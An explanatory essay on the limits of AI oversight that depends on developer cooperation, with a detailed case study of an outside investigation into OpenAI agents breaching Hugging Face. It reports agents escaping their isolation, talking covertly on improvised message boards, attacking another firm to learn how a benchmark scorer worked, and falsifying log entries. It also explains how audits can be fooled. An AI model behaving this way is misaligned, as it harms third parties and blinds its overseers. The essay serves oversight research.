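# Why AI oversight that relies on company cooperation fails when the developer is the adversary

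## What outside oversight needs from the company it examines

In third-party oversight of artificial intelligence, people outside AI companies check those companies and their systems. The few developers that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also control the models' weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the logs of what the models do, and they employ the staff who know how it all works. Governments, insurers and customers can see little of this, so they rely on outside assessors, who need the developer to give them a closer look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside assessors had no more access than an ordinary user of the product, and that assessors depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

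British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims, add independence and supplement the developer's expertise, "where appropriate". These benefits depend on a developer that wants to know about problems. If the developer withholds, selects or falsifies what assessors see, or is itself the source of the danger, whether assessment still works depends on what assessors need and where they get it.

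### What the company supplies

People often confuse four activities that are all called oversight. An evaluation measures some property of a system, such as how well a model writes working attack code. Red-teaming means attacking or probing a system to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard. An audit may include both evaluations and red-teaming. An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong.

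| Activity | What it tries to settle | What the company typically supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What a model can do, or tends to do | The model version, the period of access, the number of queries allowed, computing resources |
| Red-teaming | Whether an attacker can get harmful behaviour out of a system | The same, plus versions without safety training or with the filters switched off |
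| Audit | Whether a company's claims are true and its practices up to standard | The same, plus internal documents, training logs, records of computer use, interviews with staff, sometimes the fee |
| Incident investigation | What happened and why | Logs of the event, the models involved, time with the staff who dealt with it |

The system under test is the easiest of these to take for granted. A developer runs many models at once, including snapshots saved during training, research versions, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can be right about the flagship model and miss a riskier one, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". The same weights also behave differently under a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's), filter or set of tools. At present,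 someone who works for the developer usually decides which version the assessor gets and in what configuration.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the documents a company can give evaluators by how much they reveal. The least revealing is a yes-or-no assurance, which is only as reliable as the company that gives it. For example, OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the high end, the evaluator reads the full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts, and can see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

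The company also decides how much time outside evaluators get. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues observe that in a week, evaluators can run existing tools and catch obvious problems, but can rarely design a new test or repeat one that failed. Evaluators also need time from the company's staff, because an outsider who cannot get a question answered will misread the logs. Computing resources limit how many tests evaluators can run in the time they have. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) argues that for some tasks, more queries and more computing can make up for shallower access to the model.

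Outside assessors also need permission to publish. Developers mostly grant non-public access under one-off confidential contracts that let them influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessor's findings. In a recent break-in, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The only outside investigation was carried out under such a contract. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand, according to Goyal and colleagues, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

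### Three depths of access to a model

With *black-box access*, an assessor sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes before answering. *Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, and often the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the assessor's own data. *White-box access* gives the assessor access to the weights and all of the model's internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds *outside-the-box access*, which can accompany any of the other three and covers the model's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

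Each deeper level of access to a model lets an outside assessor test more. With black-box access, the assessor can only sample the model's responses to a tiny fraction of the inputs it might receive. Access to word probabilities lets the assessor estimate how often a rare answer would occur without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, which gives a better idea of the worst case. With full access, the assessor can alter the model's internal states directly and look for behaviour that ordinary prompts did not trigger.

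*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly on the ground that the results of such an audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This improves on reading a company's documents because the auditor watches the system act. But the guarantee holds only if the auditor is querying the same system that everybody else uses, and an auditor who can only send queries cannot establish that.

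Developers have honest reasons to limit how closely outsiders can examine their models. Outsiders have used word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. An evaluator given a version without safeguards could misuse it or lose it to someone who would. Evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them, and test transcripts can contain hazardous details, such as information about pathogens. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. But a company with something to hide can also cite security when it refuses access, and an overseer can't tell from that refusal alone whether the concern is real.

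### Error, fraud and four kinds of developer

Financial auditors have long faced this difficulty and have terms for it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets their rules in the United States, distinguishes fraud from error mainly by intent in its fraud standard, *AS 2401*. A clerk who accidentally enters an invoice twice has made an error, while a manager who alters shipping documents to record a sale early has committed fraud, even if the two misstatements are the same size.

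Detecting fraud takes different work from detecting error. An error tends to leave a trace, such as a ledger that fails to reconcile, because nobody is trying to hide it. People who commit fraud may withhold evidence, forge approvals and override controls that appear to be working, and several of them may give the auditor the same false explanation. The PCAOB therefore concedes that procedures that are effective at detecting errors may be ineffective against fraud. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to do so, and even a properly conducted audit can rest on false evidence. To detect fraud, the board suggests that auditors arrive unannounced, count stock on an unexpected date and telephone customers, all of which provide evidence that management had little chance to prepare.

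Carried over to AI, the distinction helps to separate four kinds of developer.

- A *cooperative* developer supplies what assessors ask for and does not shape it to suit itself.
- A *careless* developer deceives nobody, but its logs have gaps, its documents are out of date and its staff may not follow its written policy.
- An *uncooperative* developer openly refuses, delays or limits access.
- An *adversarial* developer appears to comply while it selects or falsifies what overseers see, or has aims that are themselves the danger.

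These labels describe conduct, and one company may earn different labels in different months. People also need not be malicious to act adversarially. The PCAOB points out that fraudulent reporting need not be a grand plan, since managers may talk themselves into an aggressive reading of the rules or a misstatement they expect to correct next quarter. An engineer who sends evaluators the better-behaved of two snapshots because the release date is close could be doing much the same thing.

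Oversight that relies on cooperation works well for developers that are careless or that openly refuse access. A careless developer's mistakes can be found, and it has no wish to defend them. Open refusal is harder to handle, but it is visible. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields. An adversarial developer doesn't refuse access, so auditors have no grounds for that inference. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lower two, the only ones they consider practicable in the near term, are less likely to detect intentional deception than honest mistakes.

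### Why a clean result can be weak evidence

The argument against relying on cooperation runs as follows.

1. An assessor's findings rest on inputs that the company controls.
2. An adversarial company chooses inputs that yield a clean result.
3. Without at least one input that the company does not control, the assessor cannot tell concealment from safety.
4. So where a company might be adversarial, a clean result is weak evidence that it is safe.

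The first premise describes present practice, and the table above provides most of the support it needs. The second is close to a definition, but it leaves out whether an adversarial company can forge its records convincingly. Some will fail, because forgery takes effort, employees talk, and doctored records can contradict one another. The argument depends mostly on the third premise.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this problem. It considers a platform that must open a special query interface to its auditors. The auditor wants to know whether the platform accepts people from a disadvantaged group at a rate at least 80% of that for everyone else. The platform knows both the queries and the measure. If its real system complies, it connects that system to the interface. If the real system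 discriminates, it looks for a different set of answers that would pass. If no such set exists, even an honest platform would fail, so the audit is useless. If one does exist, the platform serves those answers, and the auditor correctly finds that the interface is fair but learns nothing about the system customers use. Sending more queries only measures the false answers more precisely.

Their remedy is a second source that the platform does not control, such as what ordinary users see on their screens. The two sources need not match perfectly. If the auditor can predict the interface's answer from the second source with accuracy *p*, an honest platform produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − *p*, and a platform that falsifies a share *γ* of its answers produces them at a rate of *γp* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *p*). At the 94.2% accuracy the researchers had in their test on census data, those rates are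 about 6% for an honest platform and about 23% for one that falsifies a fifth of its answers. In that test, 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries gave the auditor a 70% chance of detecting manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the method fails if the auditor takes *p* from the platform, because the platform can then pass off its falsifications as expected noise.

The proof applies to fairness audits of yes-or-no decisions with a single known threshold, and it assumes the platform knows all the queries. The safety of a language model is a vaguer property, and an evaluator can keep some tests secret, at least until they arrive on the developer's servers. So the proof does not show that every attempt to deceive an AI auditor succeeds. It does show that a defence has to rely on something outside the platform's control. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists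 defences from earlier work that do this by checking the platform's answers against the auditor's own prior knowledge or an independent trusted source. The same paper adds that the auditor may be colluding with the platform, a possibility the three premises leave out.

### The same test with and without concealment

To illustrate how strongly a pass indicates that a company is safe, suppose 300 of 1,000 companies are unsafe. If a safe company passes the test 95% of the time, 665 of the 700 safe companies pass.

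Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies are unsafe and a test catches 80% of them. The other 60 pass, along with 665 safe companies, so about 8% of the companies that pass are unsafe. An overseer who initially put the chance that a company was unsafe at 30% can therefore lower it to about 8% once the company passes.

If the unsafe companies conceal their problems and the test catches only 10% of them, 270 of the 935 companies that pass are unsafe, or about 29%. The overseer's estimate before the test was 30%, so a pass lowers it by only about one percentage point, though the certificate looks the same as it did without concealment.

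| Share of unsafe companies caught | Unsafe companies that pass | All companies that pass | Chance that a company that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 725 | 8% |
| 45% | 165 | 830 | 20% |
| 10% | 270 | 935 | 29% |
| 0% | 300 | 965 | 31% |

The second row shows the result if half of the unsafe companies conceal. It is probably the most realistic of the four, but the overseer has to guess what fraction conceal. In the last row, passing is slight evidence that a company is unsafe, because safe companies sometimes fail by accident and unsafe companies that forge perfectly never fail.

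Repeating the test helps only when the company is honest. Two independent passes at 80% detection would lower the chance that a company is unsafe from 30% to about 2%. But a company that passed once with a prepared false front can present it again, so the second pass adds almost no evidence. Concealment weakens the evidence from a failure less than the evidence from a pass. With detection at 10%, 30 unsafe companies and 35 safe ones out of 1,000 would fail, so a company that failed would have about a 46% chance of being unsafe, up from 30%.

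### Is oversight by consent oversight at all?

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, a preprint from May, the philosopher Sawaf (2026) argues that governance tied to an AI system's developer is not governance at all, even in a weak form. Governing, on this account, is like refereeing or licensing in that it needs a judge whose authority does not come from the party being judged, so a football team that officiates at its own match is not refereeing.

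That verdict is easy to accept where developers write their own safety thresholds, run their own tests and decide on their own releases. Sawaf extends it to outside regulation and auditing, because regulators depend on the provider's reports and auditors depend on the provider to grant access. In both cases the provider's cooperation is the "load-bearing element", and it becomes less reliable as the threat grows more severe. He then sets a pass-or-fail test that nothing now in operation passes. An arrangement must hold against every threat, from a chatbot that misleads one user to an AI system that takes consequential action no human has sanctioned, and success against mild threats does not make up for failure against severe ones.

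He presents financial audit as a field where outsiders reach into the governed process, but financial auditors need cooperation too. Management keeps the books, answers the questions and hands over the documents, and the PCAOB admits that management can falsify all of them. If dependence on the auditee were enough to disqualify an arrangement, it would disqualify financial audit as well as AI audit. But financial audit has law behind it, so the auditee cooperates under threat of penalties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* traces auditors' duties on fraud to auditing standards and federal securities law. The international standard-setter, the IAASB (2025), tightened its fraud standard last year, and its overseer, the Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), stresses that the inherent limits of an audit do not reduce the auditor's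 responsibility.

Sawaf replies that making the law stricter would not matter, because it would still rely on provider reporting. He seems to be right about laws that only require reports, but his reply is weaker against a law that lets outsiders enter and look for themselves. He proposes an independent layer that inspects everything passing between an AI system and its users. That layer can inspect the traffic only if the developer routes it through the layer, which presumably takes either consent or a statute. By his own account, the design also leaves out models that run only in isolated environments.

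The pass-or-fail test is also too strict, because a check that catches careless developers but misses dishonest ones is still worth having, provided nobody relies on it to catch dishonesty. Legal backing doesn't guarantee that oversight will catch dishonesty either, since Enron and Wirecard both had auditors. But it makes refusing and lying riskier for the developer, and most outside assessors of AI work without it, on terms that the developer can decline to renew.

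## The outside investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software by using one particular flaw. (An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, with tools such as a command line.) OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

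OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives OpenAI's own timeline. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

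The first public evidence came from the victim, Hugging Face. According to The Record, it analysed the attack with an openly available model on its own machines because usage restrictions had blocked its forensic work. It counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI controlled none of this evidence, but the evidence covers only Hugging Face's side of the attack. Everybody depended on OpenAI's records to learn what the agents had been asked to do, how they reasoned and where else they had gone.

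OpenAI brought in three outsiders to look at some of those records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The breach reportedly triggered no mandatory report in California, and the three saw the records because OpenAI agreed to show them.

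### What the investigators could ask

The two sides reached their agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started that evening. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises. It then invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, for two days each time.

The investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how much they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh was a fair question, since perhaps 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for ways to cheat. It is also the question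 whose answer could most easily shift some of the blame to people outside OpenAI.

Everything else was out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. In effect, they investigated the agents and not the company that ran them. They did not check OpenAI's account of events either, though a reader might easily assume that one report confirmed the other because both came out on the same day.

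OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to Artifactory, the internal software store through which the agents later communicated. The investigators did not have permission to check this. OpenAI chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The investigators had some evidence for this date, because Hugging Face had independently reported cutting off access on the same day.

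The window excluded unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. Excluding the break-in also weakened the evidence inside the window. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have altered or deleted old messages before OpenAI copied the contents of the main message board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought such tampering unlikely but could not rule it out, and they had no transcripts from those days.

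A hostile company would probably start by limiting the dates and questions open to investigation, because it can hide a lot that way without forging documents. Every transcript it hands over can be genuine and complete while the worst week falls outside the dates covered. Readers of this investigation can at least see its limits, because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms publicly. A hostile company could refuse that condition, though an investigator barred from saying what was excluded would have good reason to withdraw.

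By September there were signs that the limits of the investigation's scope had mattered. Fortune (2026) reported on an episode involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki. OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose the episode. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since discovered, and said they suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. None of this contradicts the August findings. OpenAI's researchers had told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators put that in a footnote, but they had no mandate to look for the boards.

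### What METR had asked for in July

On 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what an incident investigation needs. The table compares that proposal, as The Decoder described it, with what the investigators got.

| METR's proposal in July | The investigation in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol available as a tool for analysis |
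| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope, along with the whole question of how training produced the behaviour |
| For a more thorough study, remove parts of the training data and see what changes | Out of scope for the same reason |
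| Judge whether the planned countermeasures address the causes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

It would be unfair to judge the August investigation against this whole list, because METR had itself allowed for narrower initial investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner, and this one came out within six weeks of the disclosure. METR's proposal had two halves, one on what happened and one on the root cause. But the terms made the investigation shallower and also left out almost all of the second half, which is the more useful one for assessing whether a similar incident will happen again.

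### The transcripts

The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems for transcripts themselves. OpenAI decided what data to assemble and how.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and roughly 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day of the first visit, the full set of 1.2 million entries. OpenAI said it had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find the attack, but it could leave out an agent whose part in the attack OpenAI had not yet recognized, and the investigators could not tell from the transcripts they had whether any such agent was missing.

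On the second visit, the investigators found a way to test whether their set of transcripts was complete. The message board and the transcripts recorded the same events, so they could pick messages at random from the board and look for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had therefore been working from a set of about 285 transcripts that was missing most of the attack.

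OpenAI responded by inviting the investigators back and giving them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. When they reran their test, this time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and could attribute another six to an agent in the set without finding the action. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

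This episode is the best evidence that OpenAI acted in good faith. The company replicated a test that exposed a problem with its own data, reported the result and then fixed the problem. Earlier, on 3 August, the investigators had first proposed a fuller dataset. OpenAI said that assembling one would take substantial additional time, and the investigators agreed to continue with the data they had. If they had published then, they would have reported on a minority of the attack, with a caveat to that effect.

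The test would have been less useful against a company that wanted to deceive the investigators. A sample of 100 can show that a large share of the evidence is missing, but it can easily miss a small gap. A company could hide what it most wanted to keep quiet by removing the transcripts behind 1% of the messages, or about 630 of the roughly 63,000 that were not files. A random sample of 100 would contain none of those messages about 37% of the time. When it did contain one, the missing transcript would look like part of the ordinary data loss that had already occurred.

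A larger sample would deal with that, but it would not reveal whether OpenAI had edited both the board and the transcripts, since OpenAI supplied both. If OpenAI had removed an agent's transcript along with the messages that agent wrote, every remaining message would still have had an author, and the test would have found no discrepancy at any sample size. The cross-check that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues devised for fairness audits has the same limit. Hugging Face's logs could have served as an independent source for what the agents did inside Hugging Face, but not for what they did elsewhere.

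The investigators relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and noticed no signs of editing. They did find that the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in what looked like small tests. Incident investigators therefore have to consider tampering by the models as well as by the company, because a company acting in good faith can hand over logs that its models have corrupted.

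### The model that nobody could run

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". Wijk and colleagues shorten this to HPIM, and they could not query the model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Without access to the model, the investigators could read what the agents did but could not run experiments. They could not give HPIM the same task with a clearer instruction to stay within bounds, or offer it an easy way to alert a human, and see whether it behaved differently. Their classifier found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and in none of them did the agent do so. Someone with access to the model could probably test in an afternoon whether a visible reporting channel would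 have changed that, but the investigators could only guess from transcripts.

OpenAI's reason for locking HPIM away is plausible, because a company should restrict who can run a model that has just helped break into another firm. But a company that feared what its model would do in front of outsiders could impose the same restriction. Supervised access on an isolated machine would have addressed much of the security concern, and a company that refused even that would have more to explain. The public also knows little about how OpenAI made HPIM, because OpenAI redacted some of the context on its training and use as intellectual property.

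### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's model

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR took no payment for the investigation, in line with its standard policy, which allows free credits. The credits are not income, since METR couldn't spend them on salaries, but the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without them.

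OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. It raised the limit on how fast they could process text from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. When the model's cybersecurity filters got in the way, OpenAI provided access without them. But these were OpenAI's decisions, and a company that wanted a weak report could have left the limit at 40 million and the filters on, and described both as standard policy. Since the queries ran through OpenAI's own service, it could presumably also have watched which leads the investigators were following.

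The choice of model was also a problem, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a misleading description, and the analysis agent that summarized the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

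Wijk and colleagues state that their method was not robust to deception by the analysis agents. They saw no specific case of lying but were not confident that they would have caught one. The agents did make ordinary errors. One missed a large amount of data while drafting a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check.

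Another arrangement is possible, since Hugging Face had done its forensic work with a model running on its own machines. A different developer's model might make as many mistakes, but its mistakes would be less likely to favour the agents under investigation, and the company under investigation would not be supplying it. OpenAI might reasonably object to sending its unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor's servers, but that objection would be much weaker if an open model ran on an isolated computer in OpenAI's building.

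### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the high-level scope and terms. Much of what it removed was technical detail, such as how much computation each agent had left or how often the agents' working environments crashed and restarted. Its limit on quoting the agents' reasoning mattered more. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as paraphrases.

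Developers have a reason to guard a model's raw reasoning, since competitors might use it to work out how the model was trained or to train their own. But much of the dispute over an incident like this one is about what the agents understood and intended, and the cap limits how much of the exact wording readers can see when judging that. With a paraphrase, readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation, and the investigators admit they were sometimes unsure what the original meant. A hostile company could set the cap at zero, or use it to keep out the most damaging excerpts, and also cite intellectual property as the reason.

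To guard against undisclosed redactions, the investigators stated on the first page that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the gap, they would have had to say so in that statement. This is a good safeguard and probably deters the crudest abuse, but it works only as long as the investigators are willing to publish an unfavourable version of the statement.

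OpenAI's redaction right had a precedent. In May, METR had published a report on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and those companies also approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. According to METR's summary of that project, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no editorial control. The separation between approving disclosures and influencing the text was less clear in August. OpenAI commented on successive drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis and tone in response, as well as correcting errors. They made these changes voluntarily, and many of the comments were presumably right. OpenAI also used the investigators' findings in its own report, which they did not see before it was published.

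They also did much of the writing between visits, when they had only the notes and drafts they could take with them. They flag some anecdotes that they had no chance to check again. Investigators who can't return to the logs freely have to guess which details a critic will ask about later.

### Hoping to be invited again

In a footnote, the report's investigators discuss their own incentives. METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it wants them to share information about incidents voluntarily. The investigators write that they were aware their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

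An investigator can feel pressure to go easy on a developer without any threat or bribe. Only a handful of companies can grant the access that METR needs. A harsh sentence may make the present report a little clearer, but it may also lose METR the next investigation, and other developers are watching to see how OpenAI fares. An investigator who cares about safety may decide that the next investigation matters more. This pressure is harder to resist than a bribe, because an honest person knows to refuse a bribe but can believe that going easy is the conscientious choice.

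Outsiders can't measure how much redaction changed the report. The assurance covers the claims the investigators made, but not those they softened or dropped during redaction, and readers don't know which those were. The text gives some reason to think the effect was small. The investigators list at length what OpenAI excluded, concede that they relied on a model involved in the attack, and report that agents knew the attack was outside their task and mostly carried on anyway. Investigators intent on flattering OpenAI would have left out much of this, and certainly the footnote. Wijk and colleagues also thank OpenAI repeatedly and call the exercise an "excellent precedent". These passages probably deserve more skepticism, because a wish to be invited back would affect them most directly.

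A hostile company could exploit this without editing a draft, just by making it known that it will be selective about its next investigators.

### Whether this is a good precedent

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thinks OpenAI's terms made an independent investigation impossible. Fortune reports that he compared it to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read the documents. The part about the wreckage seems overstated, since OpenAI says it locked HPIM away, not that it deleted it, and the investigators ended up with most of the transcripts for the period they were studying. The comparison works better for showing who is in charge. Crash investigators don't need the airline's permission to visit the site, and the airline doesn't decide which week of maintenance records they may read.

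Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides compare the investigation with different things. METR compares it with the usual situation, in which there is no outside investigator, and by that standard it was plainly an improvement. For example, The Decoder, writing after OpenAI had admitted responsibility, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. The three investigators found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. This finding changes our understanding of what the agents were trying to do, and it came from outsiders reading OpenAI's files. Wildeford compares the investigation with one that OpenAI could not have shaped, and by that standard it falls well short.

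The right comparison depends on whether invited investigations lead to stronger ones or replace them. There is a little evidence on this, and it isn't encouraging. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August with questions about its security incidents. In its reply, OpenAI referred him to the work by METR and Redwood, among other things. Casar wrote back that the reply was insufficient and that OpenAI had still not released the logs he had asked for. Referring him to a published report was understandable, but the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the compromise, so OpenAI could not use their report to answer questions about either.

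Other officials have asked for much of what the seven questions left out. In a letter dated 4 August, attorneys general from several states asked OpenAI for all materials on its discovery of the intrusion, the pre-release model and its internal investigation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026). The letter is only a request, and OpenAI may dispute how much it has to hand over. But state attorneys general can generally follow up with a subpoena, and they do not need OpenAI's invitation to continue investigating.

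## Negotiations over evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Under embedded evaluation, people employed by an outside organization work inside an AI company for weeks or months and study its models while the company is still training and using them. An embedded evaluator would already have been at OpenAI when the Hugging Face breach happened, whereas the investigators arrived only afterward.

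Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the reasons for the change in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. No test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. The practice had already begun to change. Assessors received early snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model as well as the launch candidates, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), but they were still testing what OpenAI sent them.

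### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for a law that would require testing by qualified third parties and let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he offered a step Anthropic could take without a law, which was to take in embedded evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Reuters quotes him as saying that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match the offer, and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

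Amodei and Altman promised evaluators both an employee's access and an outside critic's freedom to publish. Companies usually let employees see a great deal because employees have signed away the right to publish it, and outside critics, who can publish freely, see little. Most of the argument since that promise has been about whether a company will really grant both.

On 22 September, OpenAI added conditions by publishing four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer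 Geoffrey Hinton.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord does not explain how the reviews should work. It extended the idea of outside review to companies that had made no pledge in September, but its commitments are much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised. A company could presumably meet them by commissioning a short confidential review from a consultancy.

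### Faculty and the choice of evaluator

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's staff are to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. When Anthropic announced the choice, it had not settled what the evaluators could see or how they would report it, and said there were "as yet, no standards" for either (CNBC, 2026). Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits that would use their own funds.

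Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. It adds that evaluators have argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant commercial dealings with the laboratory. This doesn't show that Faculty will go easy on Anthropic. Accenture could survive losing one evaluation contract far more easily than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, could survive losing its access to laboratories. But Accenture, unlike METR, could also lose sales unrelated to evaluation after an unfavourable report.

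A company that selects its own evaluator can get a favorable report even from an honest one, by choosing a firm that specializes in something other than the company's weakest area or one whose past reports were mild. The public never learns who else was willing to do the job. Paying the evaluator adds to the problem. In an experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully when the firms they audited no longer chose and paid them.

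### What Reuters reported in October

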